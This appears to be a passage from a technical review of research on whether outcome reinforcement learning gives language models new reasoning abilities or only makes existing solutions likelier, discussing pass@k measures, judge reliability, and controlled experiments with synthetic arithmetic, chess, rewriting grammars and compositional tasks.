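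Outcome RL should be much better at changing which methods a model uses than at teaching it new facts. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years and the model had no idea which, it would need hundreds of guesses before a pass-or-fail check confirmed the right one, whereas a single sentence of text could state the year.

A weak signal can still teach new skills if there is enough of it. Ord points out that DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games reached superhuman level through reinforcement learning, although what they learned in one game usually didn't help them in another. He expects reinforcement learning to similarly give language models large gains on the tasks developers choose for training, but less of the broad improvement that came from scaling up pretraining.

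## Does reinforcement learning add ability, or make existing solutions likelier?

After outcome RL, a model may score higher because it can solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it solves the same problems more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the model many attempts at each problem.

### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

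$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For p = 1% and k = 256, this comes to about 92%. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test would score about 1% with one attempt per problem, while a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest would score 60%. With more attempts, the first model's score would rise and the second's would stay at 60%, so the first would overtake the second at the 92nd attempt.

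Researchers call it *sharpening* when training makes a model's existing answers more likely without adding new ones. Sharpening towards correct answers should raise pass@1, but at large k it should leave pass@k unchanged or lower it. If outcome RL adds ability, pass@k should rise at large k too.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and a Llama base model with 8 billion, with versions trained by outcome RL directly after pretraining. The RL models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight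 base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version with 128 attempts per problem.

The RL models also solved almost no problems that their starting models couldn't. Given repeated attempts at the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-weight model through training with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

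| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in the first-attempt score came in the first 150 training steps, while the score at 256 attempts fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, the first-attempt score rose another 3.2 points and the score at 256 attempts fell another 4.4. Changing the algorithm made little difference. The six that Yue and colleagues tried all scored between 67.0% and 69.7% at 256 attempts, close to the base model's score.

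Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could have written the RL model's solutions by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average next-token loss over an answer. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical answers. The researchers concluded that the base model already contained all of the RL model's reasoning.

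That is a strong conclusion to draw from two problems, and perplexity, as an average over tokens, can hide the differences that matter most. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens. At ten of them, the RL model picks a token that has only a 1% probability under the base model, which would almost always pick a different one. Those ten choices raise the answer's perplexity under the base model by only about 5%, but they make the whole answer about 10^20 times less likely.

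By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1 (DeepSeek-AI trained it on R1's solutions) stayed well ahead of its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a stronger teacher can add reasoning patterns that outcome RL doesn't.

### Which problems improve

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 answers to each problem from two small Qwen models, before and after outcome RL. They sorted the problems by how often the base model had solved them. After RL, the smaller model's success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training problems where it had originally got between 65 and 128 answers right, and by 0.6 points where it had got only one to four right.

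One proposed explanation for losses on hard problems is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. The weight updates therefore come from easier problems, and they may make a rare solution to a hard problem even rarer. Among test problems that the base model had solved one to four times, 17% dropped to zero after training, 61% stayed in the same range, and 22% improved, so training had mixed effects on the hardest problems.

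Experiments with models trained from scratch on open data also suggest that outcome RL mostly amplifies what a model learned in pretraining. PPO, GRPO and a simpler method called expert iteration all led the model to produce mostly one kind of output, which it had already learned in pretraining. That kind differed between models of different sizes, even when they were pretrained on the same data. However, training on simple questions also improved results on harder ones.

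If outcome RL only makes correct answers more likely, a model might learn just as much by imitating its own correct answers. Kim and colleagues trained the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers per problem, which raised its accuracy on test problems from 62.6% to 63.4%. Outcome RL raised it to 74.8%, and training the base model on the RL model's answers raised it to 74.2%. The researchers conclude that outcome RL produced better answers than any the base model would have written.

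The number of rounds could also explain this. Selecting correct answers once is a single round of STaR, the method Tsilivis and colleagues used on parity, where each round only doubled the odds of a good answer. Outcome RL repeats the selection hundreds of times, and many small shifts can make an answer common even if it was almost absent at first. Whether such an answer counts as new is then partly a matter of definition. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if all 256 answers are wrong, but 256 wrong answers show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1.2%.

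Kim and colleagues also found that distillation doesn't always extend what a model can solve. When they trained a model on a teacher's answers to only those problems the base model could already solve, first-attempt accuracy rose but accuracy on the hardest problems fell, much as it had with outcome RL. DeepSeek-AI's own distilled model, reportedly trained on 800,000 of R1's answers, did solve more problems. Kim and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge rather than a better style of reasoning, although the amount of training may also have contributed.

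### Lucky guesses and remembered answers

A correct answer counts toward pass@k however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model's success at large k might therefore reflect guessing more than reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, with valid reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of them. The RL model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning in at least one solution for 23. Correct programs are harder to guess because they have to pass every test case, and the models without outcome RL also caught up on programming problems.

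In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an answer only if the result is right and a second model approves the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by outcome RL. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model. On the stricter measure, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts, but showed no improvement on Minerva.

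They also explain how a reward based only on the final answer could still improve the reasoning. GRPO makes sound chains of thought more common if they reach the right answer more often than flawed ones do, for the same reason that it makes useful steps more common. But the model has to write some sound chains before the reward can reinforce them, so this argument is compatible with sharpening.

The stricter measure is reliable only if the model judging the reasoning can detect errors. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 solutions with correct answers. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. When the researchers changed only the final answer, the judge still approved 71%. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong final answers but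 also missed the altered steps. The RL model's lead on the stricter measure is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. Wen and colleagues did find flawed reasoning behind many of the base model's correct AIME answers when they read them, but this doesn't establish how often it happened.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) uses no judge and counts a problem as solved only if the model solves it in at least a set share of its attempts. With a threshold of 5%, the imaginary model that solves every problem in 1% of its attempts would score zero, and the one that always solves 60% of the problems would score 60%. This removes most lucky guesses, but it also removes the rare valid solutions that the dispute is about.

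A base model might also have memorised an answer from its training text. On two older tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, Qwen2.5-32B found the right answers within a few attempts, and outcome RL made less difference. Wen and colleagues say the problems may have been easy for the model or may have been in its pretraining data, and that they can't tell which without knowing what that data contained. If the model had memorised solutions, its pass@k would overstate its reasoning, and outcome RL could raise pass@1 just by making recall more reliable. AIME 2025 is better evidence because the competition took place after the model's training data ended, and the RL model's lead on the stricter measure was especially large there. Possible memorisation affects much of the debate because most of the experiments use Qwen models.

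### Do longer runs change the result?

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon for a model to explore, and had often covered only one subject, such as mathematics. They trained a model called ProRL for longer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports their claim that prolonged training keeps the RL model ahead of the one it started from. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes more mixed results, with ProRL continuing to extend what it could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar ones, but levelling off on others.

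Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested ProRL and eight other public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Noisy pass@k curves can cross by chance, so Yang required clear evidence that the RL model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Only one of the nine met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after Yang corrected for testing multiple models.

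Yang also found that limits on answer length distort the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ProRL's starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 2.0% for ProRL. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so part of ProRL's apparent advantage came from finishing more of its answers. Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the RL training data of one of the models. Under these conditions, ProRL fell behind its starting model at somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Another model with 1.5 billion weights did much the same, but two with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss within 128 attempts.

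ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After outcome RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. This unevenness can lower pass@k even when the average success rate rises. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 2% and lowers the other to 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 1.005%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%.

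Across the models Yang studied, outcome RL improved accuracy on hard problems on average. The losses at large k came from 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these, the RL model gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution for it to continue, the model failed on most of them. Outcome RL therefore made some rare solutions easy to sample and nearly eliminated others, rather than making every existing solution likelier.

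Yang's own training runs are the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can really reduce the number of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts at each (large k). Yang trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems. They fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

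### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that sharpening depends on what happens before outcome RL. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied GRPO to copies saved during pretraining. For a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially, although some runs on such early copies failed.

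Bansal and colleagues got a different result when they first fine-tuned the model on one worked solution per problem. Fine-tuning raised pass@32, and the outcome RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already learned solutions to those problems from the examples, so outcome RL refined those solutions instead of finding others.

However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since Yang's models fell behind only after about 200. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to outcome RL, and the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones. SFT can't be the only cause of sharpening, then, unless Qwen's pretraining data already contained many worked solutions of the kind used in SFT. The early copies also couldn't reliably follow the question-and-answer format, and the reward included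 points for format, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

Bansal and colleagues' results on harder problems fit the theory that outcome RL depends on what pretraining provides. On MATH, applying outcome RL directly was less effective than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and other reasoning text to pretraining made outcome RL as effective as SFT. Using a model four times as large did not increase the gain from outcome RL.

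### Sharpening without rewards

A model's answers can also be sharpened without training, which allows a direct test of how much sharpening achieves. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used power sampling, which is designed to choose answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. An answer that was twice as likely as another would become 16 times as likely.

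On MATH-500, power sampling raised the first-attempt accuracy of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights from 71.1% to 73.5%, while outcome RL raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% after outcome RL. So outcome RL does more than favour answers that were already likely under the base model. But power sampling doesn't take correctness into account, and it also produced more unfinished and repetitive answers. Its lower scores therefore don't rule out that outcome RL works by making the base model's existing correct solutions likelier.

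Other results from the same experiments suggest that the base model already had much of the ability. On 120 AIME problems, outcome RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the RL model always did, raised it to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it must have made the base model more likely to use a way of working it already had. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the remaining gain by using the RL model's choices at about 4% of tokens. Given 256 attempts, this hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, so a model can keep most of the improvement in accuracy while losing less of the variety in its attempts.

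*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found small improvements at large k with ordinary GRPO. On 90 AIME problems, GRPO raised pass@256 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights from 57.8% to 60.0%, or two more problems. A method that used a teacher's guidance on problems the model couldn't solve reached 70.0%, nine problems more than ordinary GRPO. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard outcome RL to the lack of rewards on such problems. A teacher's guidance gets around that lack, but the extra ability may then come partly from the teacher.

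*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. Training on hard problems can enable a model to solve new ones, but the model also forgets how to solve some easier ones. In subjects where it has trained heavily, the forgetting hides the gains. On unfamiliar tasks it forgets little, so pass@k can rise. This would explain why ProRL improved results on some kinds of task and not others, and why an average over a whole test can show no progress even though the model has learned to solve new problems.

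### Small models and short runs

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights, and many had fewer than 5 billion. Yue and colleagues followed their model for 450 training steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a copy saved after 460, whereas DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400. The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 use far more reinforcement learning than any of these experiments, but publish little about it. Outsiders can't compare pass@k before and after that training without access to the base models.

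Longer training could increase or reduce the number of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, more steps reduced the number the model could solve within 256 attempts. But practice on easier problems can also make harder ones solvable, and a run of a few hundred steps might end before that happens.

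## What can reinforcement learning add when the pretraining data are known?

Suppose a Qwen model fails all 256 attempts at a competition problem, then solves it after outcome RL. RL may have produced a new method, or the method may have appeared on a few web pages in the pretraining text. To find out, a researcher would have to search trillions of tokens for a method that could be worded in any way and applied to many different problems. The companies that train these models rarely release that text.

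The unknown text can also affect how well outcome RL works. This kind of RL works much better on Qwen models than on Llama models, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) identifies mid-training as a likely reason. Mid-training is next-token training on a narrower selection of text, done between pretraining and RL. The paper cites an experiment in which Llama models given mid-training on structured reasoning did about as well after RL as stronger Qwen models. An RL experiment on Qwen may therefore partly measure the effect of undisclosed training text.

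Some researchers avoid this problem by controlling all the training text. Their networks are small and most of their tasks are artificial, but they know what each network was trained on before RL began.

### Word problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained a network with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems with worked solutions. A simple problem might involve finding the total number of animals in a zoo with 2 elephants and 4 more lions than elephants, which takes two arithmetic operations. The pretraining problems took between 2 and 10 operations.

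The researchers then trained the network with GRPO on about 200,000 more problems, rewarding correct final answers. In the tests, they used a stricter standard and counted a solution only if the network got every intermediate quantity right, derived each from the right earlier quantities and reached the right total. A program could check this because it had generated the problems. This check removes most of the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret on competition problems.

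On problems with 2–10 operations, outcome RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as sharpening predicts. The network could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11–14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15–20 operations. Training on problems with 17–20 operations achieved very little because the network almost never earned a reward, a failure that coverage theory predicts.

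The researchers also varied how many of the pretraining problems came from the hard end of the 2–10 range, and trained each resulting network on problems with 11–14 operations. The table gives the change in pass@128 after RL, in percentage points:

| Hard problems in pretraining | 2–10 operations | 11–14 operations | 15–20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1.7 | +29.0 | +5.9 |
| 5% | −0.5 | +29.2 | +10.4 |
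| 20% | −1.1 | +16.6 | +22.1 |
| 33.3% | −0.7 | +45.3 | +18.0 |
| 50% | −0.4 | +42.0 | +25.8 |

The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 42%, which matches the 42.0 points in the last row. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that RL adds less once pretraining covers hard problems well. These numbers don't support that conclusion, since the largest gains on both sets of longer problems came when a third or a half of the pretraining problems were hard. The gains for 11–14 operations also go from 29 to 17 to 45 points, so some of the differences between rows may be noise.

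The paper calls an increase in pass@128 a true capability gain, but 128 attempts can miss problems that the starting network rarely solves. If a network solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 47% chance of solving it within 128 attempts and a 99% chance within 1,024. Part of the 42 points could therefore come from problems that the starting network would have solved with more attempts.

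Rewarding only the final answer also allowed flawed reasoning. When the researchers gave 80% of the reward for correct intermediate steps and 20% for the answer, pass@1 on problems with 15–20 operations rose from 5.6% to 9.9%, and pass@128 rose from 23.2% to 27.7%.

### A setting that pretraining hardly mentions

The same problem can be about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used such problems to test whether outcome RL could extend a skill to a setting that was rare or absent in pretraining. Nearly all the pretraining problems were about zoos and took 2–20 operations. The school problems took only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Half the RL problems were about schools, and these took up to 20 operations.

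Outcome RL failed to teach the network to solve longer school problems when school problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The network had practised long solutions only on zoo problems, and it apparently needed some familiarity with the school setting before RL could teach it to use long solutions there.

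It would be easy to read too much into the 1% figure. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text about schools. The researchers used only one size of dataset, so the results don't show whether the share matters or the absolute amount. Two further experiments show that the threshold also depends on the kind of problem and on the RL data:

- When the school problems in pretraining took 2–20 operations instead of two, 0.1% was enough. The network then improved on school problems even if it practised only on zoos during RL.
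- When 1% of pretraining consisted of two-operation school problems, RL on zoo problems alone did little for schools, and so did RL with 1% of school problems. With 10%, pass@128 on schools rose by more than 76 points.

In the second case, a seed in pretraining was not enough, and the RL data had to include the rare setting too.

### Spending the same computation on mid-training

The network could also have learned the longer problems from worked solutions. To compare the two methods fairly, Zhang, Neubig and Yue converted the cost of RL into tokens of next-token training:

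$$T_{\mathrm{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

where N is the number of practice problems, r is the number of sampled answers to each and L is the maximum length of a problem and answer. With six answers and a length of 2,048 tokens, practising one problem costs as much computation as training on about 20,000 tokens of text.

Researchers divided a fixed training budget between RL and mid-training, mostly on problems with 11–14 operations. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. For problems with 15–20 operations, spending 80% on RL worked better. Mid-training on worked solutions was therefore the more efficient way to learn problems like those in the data, while RL helped more with longer problems.

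The paper reports that mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by "+10.8%" on the longest problems, but does not specify whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. If RL alone had a pass@128 of 23%, a relative gain of 10.8% would be only about 2.5 points. The advantage also depended on the measure and the budget. With budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on these problems.

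### Chess from the first move

In chess, researchers can use millions of real games and still check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The training text contained only moves, each written as four tokens.

They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with synthetic chains of thought. Each chain of thought was a tree of several possible continuations of the game, sampled from a pretrained model, followed by the solution. In the last stage, they used GRPO with a reward of zero unless the model found every move of a puzzle's solution.

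Pretraining had two effects on the later stage. Over the range that they studied, Shen and colleagues describe first-attempt accuracy after RL as

$$R(C)=R_{\mathrm{ref}}+B\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where C is the computation spent on RL and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. R_ref is the accuracy at that reference amount, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher R_ref, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the reference amount. Models that had trained on more games also had a larger B, so they improved faster. If B rose from 5 to 8 points, for example, spending 100 times as much on RL would add 16 points instead of 10.

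Starting RL too early is therefore wasteful. When the budget for a given model was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best pass@1. The RL share that gave the best pass@1 grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. Pass@16 improved with RL in that model, the smallest, but stayed almost flat in the larger ones, where more pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

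### What happens to the probability of the right move

Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of each move before and after RL. They first tested the simplest version of sharpening, in which RL raises all the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the same power, as power sampling does. This version described the changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied a lot between positions.

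On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, RL more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. The second change helps explain why pass@16 barely improved even though RL also made some correct moves more likely. Yang observed something similar in competition problems that models could no longer solve after RL, where they kept giving the same wrong answer.

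Shen and colleagues describe the rescued moves as nearly absent before RL, but 5% is a generous limit for "nearly absent". In a position with 30 legal moves, random play would choose each move 3.3% of the time. A model that plays a move 5% of the time has a 56% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. The limit is stricter for a whole puzzle, because the model has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of playing a solution with three such moves.

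The comparison also uses the fine-tuned model as its baseline. If fine-tuning had made a good move less likely, RL could have restored a move learned in pretraining rather than discovered a new one. The measured changes therefore show that RL does more than make the fine-tuned model's most likely moves even more likely, but they don't show that the good moves it made more likely were new to the model.

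After RL, the models' chains of thought also included more alternatives at each point and better moves, but they didn't extend further ahead. The models still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves.

The fine-tuning examples can also determine whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-weight language model on chess. The model played best after RL when it had been fine-tuned to name the best move directly, but its reasoning then often disagreed with the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, with reasoning that matched the chosen move.

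### The same curve in mathematical text

Shen and colleagues repeated the scaling part of their study in ordinary language. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages, and saved 14 copies of the model as it trained. They then gave each copy the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RL on mathematics problems.

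As in chess, copies with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and copies that had trained on more tokens improved faster. But this experiment used only one model size, so loss fell as training increased, and it can't separate the two effects as the chess models could. It also measured only first-attempt accuracy, so it didn't test whether RL makes unlikely correct solutions likely in mathematics, as it does with moves in chess.

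### New strategies in a known grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a world in which a program can recognise a new strategy. It has an alphabet of 20 symbols and a fixed set of rules for replacing one symbol with a string. Suppose three of the rules are:

- a can become bc.
- b can become dff.
- c can become ae.

The rules also work backwards. A network can reduce the string dffae to a single symbol in three steps, by turning dff into b, then ae into c, then bc into a. The pretraining data consisted of long chains of such steps in both directions, chosen at random and without any goal.

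In the RL stage, the network received a string and had to reduce it to the symbol from which a program had expanded it. The reward was 1 if the final symbol was right and each step began where the last one had ended. The steps themselves could break the rules without affecting the reward. A separate program, which played no part in training, then sorted every step that the network wrote into four kinds:

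- **Primitive:** one of the original rules, such as dff → b.
- **Macro:** several dependent steps in one, such as bae → a, which combines ae → c and bc → a.
- **Parallel:** independent steps done at once, such as dffae → bc.
- **Spurious:** anything that doesn't follow from the rules.

Macro and parallel steps count as new because pretraining included neither. The network had a limit of 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one primitive step at a time, so solving them required shortcuts.

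The pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Outcome RL made such problems solvable within 16 attempts, although it trained the network only on problems from the three easier levels. For the first 5,000 rounds of training, the network mainly got better at primitive steps. Then macros became more common, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered primitive steps. By the end, most of the macros the network used were reused from earlier in training.

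### Why imitation of the successes did worse

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method much like STaR, which trains the network on its own successful answers. The STaR-like method improved faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, most of them spurious.

The reason lies in how each method treats a bad step inside a successful answer. Imitation copies the whole answer, including the bad step. With GRPO, if n of G answers succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the overall push on that step is proportional to

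$$\frac{k^{+}}{n}-\frac{k^{-}}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of eight answers succeed, and a spurious shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is less frequent among the successes (0.50) than among the failures (0.83). Imitation uses only the successes, so the one containing the shortcut makes it more likely. The failed answers thus helped the network separate valid shortcuts from invalid ones, although the reward did not include a check of the rules.

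This also qualifies an argument from the parity experiments, where repeated filtering and GRPO both worked. The network's long answers in that task were already correct at every step, so there were no bad steps for it to learn by imitation.

### Sequences mattered more than frequency

Abdulsalam and colleagues also changed the pretraining data. When backward steps, which shorten a string, were rare, the network never reliably developed macros during RL. Raising the weight of backward steps in the data made macros appear earlier and more often. But this change made backward steps both more common and more likely to follow one another, so the result doesn't separate the two effects.

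To separate the effect of the total number of backward steps from the effect of how many came in a row, the researchers made a dataset with as many backward steps as one of the successful versions but fewer in a row. The network trained on it did about as badly as one trained on far fewer backward steps. The dataset contained enough examples of the rules, but too few of them were parts of a longer reduction.

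A prediction based on how often the pretraining text uses a rule would have been wrong here, because the two datasets used the rule nearly the same number of times.

### From letters to logic circuits

The grammar has two weaknesses as a test of new ability. Its hard problems are hard because of the token limit. The pretrained network lacked short solutions to them, but with a longer limit it might have solved more of them in small steps. The macros are also fixed strings, so the network could have memorised the ones that earned rewards.

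Abdulsalam and colleagues addressed the second concern with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, and logic-gate circuits. They gave the gates meaningless names and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. On circuits too long for this method, the fine-tuned model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

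The model could apply its macros to new variables. It also reduced "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, because the part in brackets is always false. Training had neither shown nor required this shortcut, and the model applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits. But Qwen's pretraining text almost certainly includes Boolean algebra, and giving the gates meaningless names doesn't remove that knowledge. The circuits provide good evidence that the model learned operations instead of strings, but weaker evidence than the grammar does that those operations were new.

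### Practising the parts and practising the whole

A model that can apply two functions separately may still fail to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using functions that transform strings. A simple example would be reversing a word and then doubling each letter. They concluded that RL can teach a model to combine functions it already knows, including in new combinations that the base model can't handle. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment began with a large pretrained model, which may already have learned to combine such operations from its training text.

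The amount of training needed before RL seems to vary. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Outcome RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when SFT had included some two-part chains, but the same RL brought no improvement when SFT had taught only the separate parts. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. The failure may occur because a model that never links two parts will almost never complete a chain of three, which leaves RL almost no successes to reinforce.

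*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on parts and wholes more directly, using data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. The study applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Instruct in two ways. One version trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list, and the other trained on sequences in which each operation acts on the result of the last. Both received a reward for the correct final state. The researchers trained on problems of length 5–10, tested up to length 30, and drew the structure of each task as a graph showing which results each operation needs.

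They distinguished three kinds of combination:

1. **One operation repeated**, such as a series of insertions. Practice on single insertions helped slightly, and practice on whole sequences helped much more.
2. **Different operations in sequence**, such as insertions mixed with deletions. Practice on single operations gave little or no benefit. The same was true of a Llama model and an OLMo model.
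3. **Separate branches that later join.** To add 3, 2, 4 and 5 in pairs, a model must work out 3 + 2 = 5, keep the 5 while it works out 4 + 5 = 9, and then combine them. The researchers used a data structure built in this way. The models could do each operation almost perfectly, but after practice on single operations their accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero as it grew. Practice on whole tasks helped a lot, although accuracy still fell steeply with length.

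Transfer in the other direction was much easier. Models that practised whole sequences also did well on single operations.

### Why the parts don't add up

He and colleagues give a bound that explains much of this. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations, and let C_T measure how badly the practice problems cover the situations that arise in a task of T steps. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le C_T\,\varepsilon$$

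If the practice problems match those situations perfectly, C_T equals T. With an error rate of 0.5% and 20 steps, the chance of failure is at most 10%. If one of the situations is ten times rarer in practice than in the full task, C_T can reach 200, which raises the bound to 100% and leaves no guarantee of success. When branches join, some situations never arise in single operations, so the bound doesn't apply, and even perfect accuracy on those operations doesn't guarantee any accuracy on the full task.

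This guarantee covers the worst case, so a real model may do better. But *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark that tests mathematical skills separately and in combination, found the same pattern. RL on individual skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, yet in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that required two of those skills together. In most settings, accuracy also stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of strategy from the one the models had practised.

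Neither result shows that RL can't teach a model to combine skills. He et al. got large gains when the model practised combined tasks, and those gains carried over to longer combined tasks. The gains were modest on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as working in several dimensions.

### Taking steps apart

Outcome RL can also separate steps that a model has learned only in combination. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on chains of an even number of additions, subtractions and multiplications, with every written step covering two operations. The models could then solve longer chains with an even number of operations, but they did about as well as guessing on chains with an odd number, because one operation was always left over.

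The researchers then applied GRPO to problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations and rewarded correct answers. The models learned to solve odd-numbered problems with up to 103 operations. Their answers first grew longer and then shorter. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models broke every problem into single steps at first, then returned to double steps and used a single step only for the leftover operation.

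Both models had already seen many single additions in pretraining. SFT then taught them a rigid format, and RL may simply have freed them from it. The experiment shows that RL can undo a restriction that SFT imposed, but it doesn't establish that the single steps were new.

### Which conditions recur

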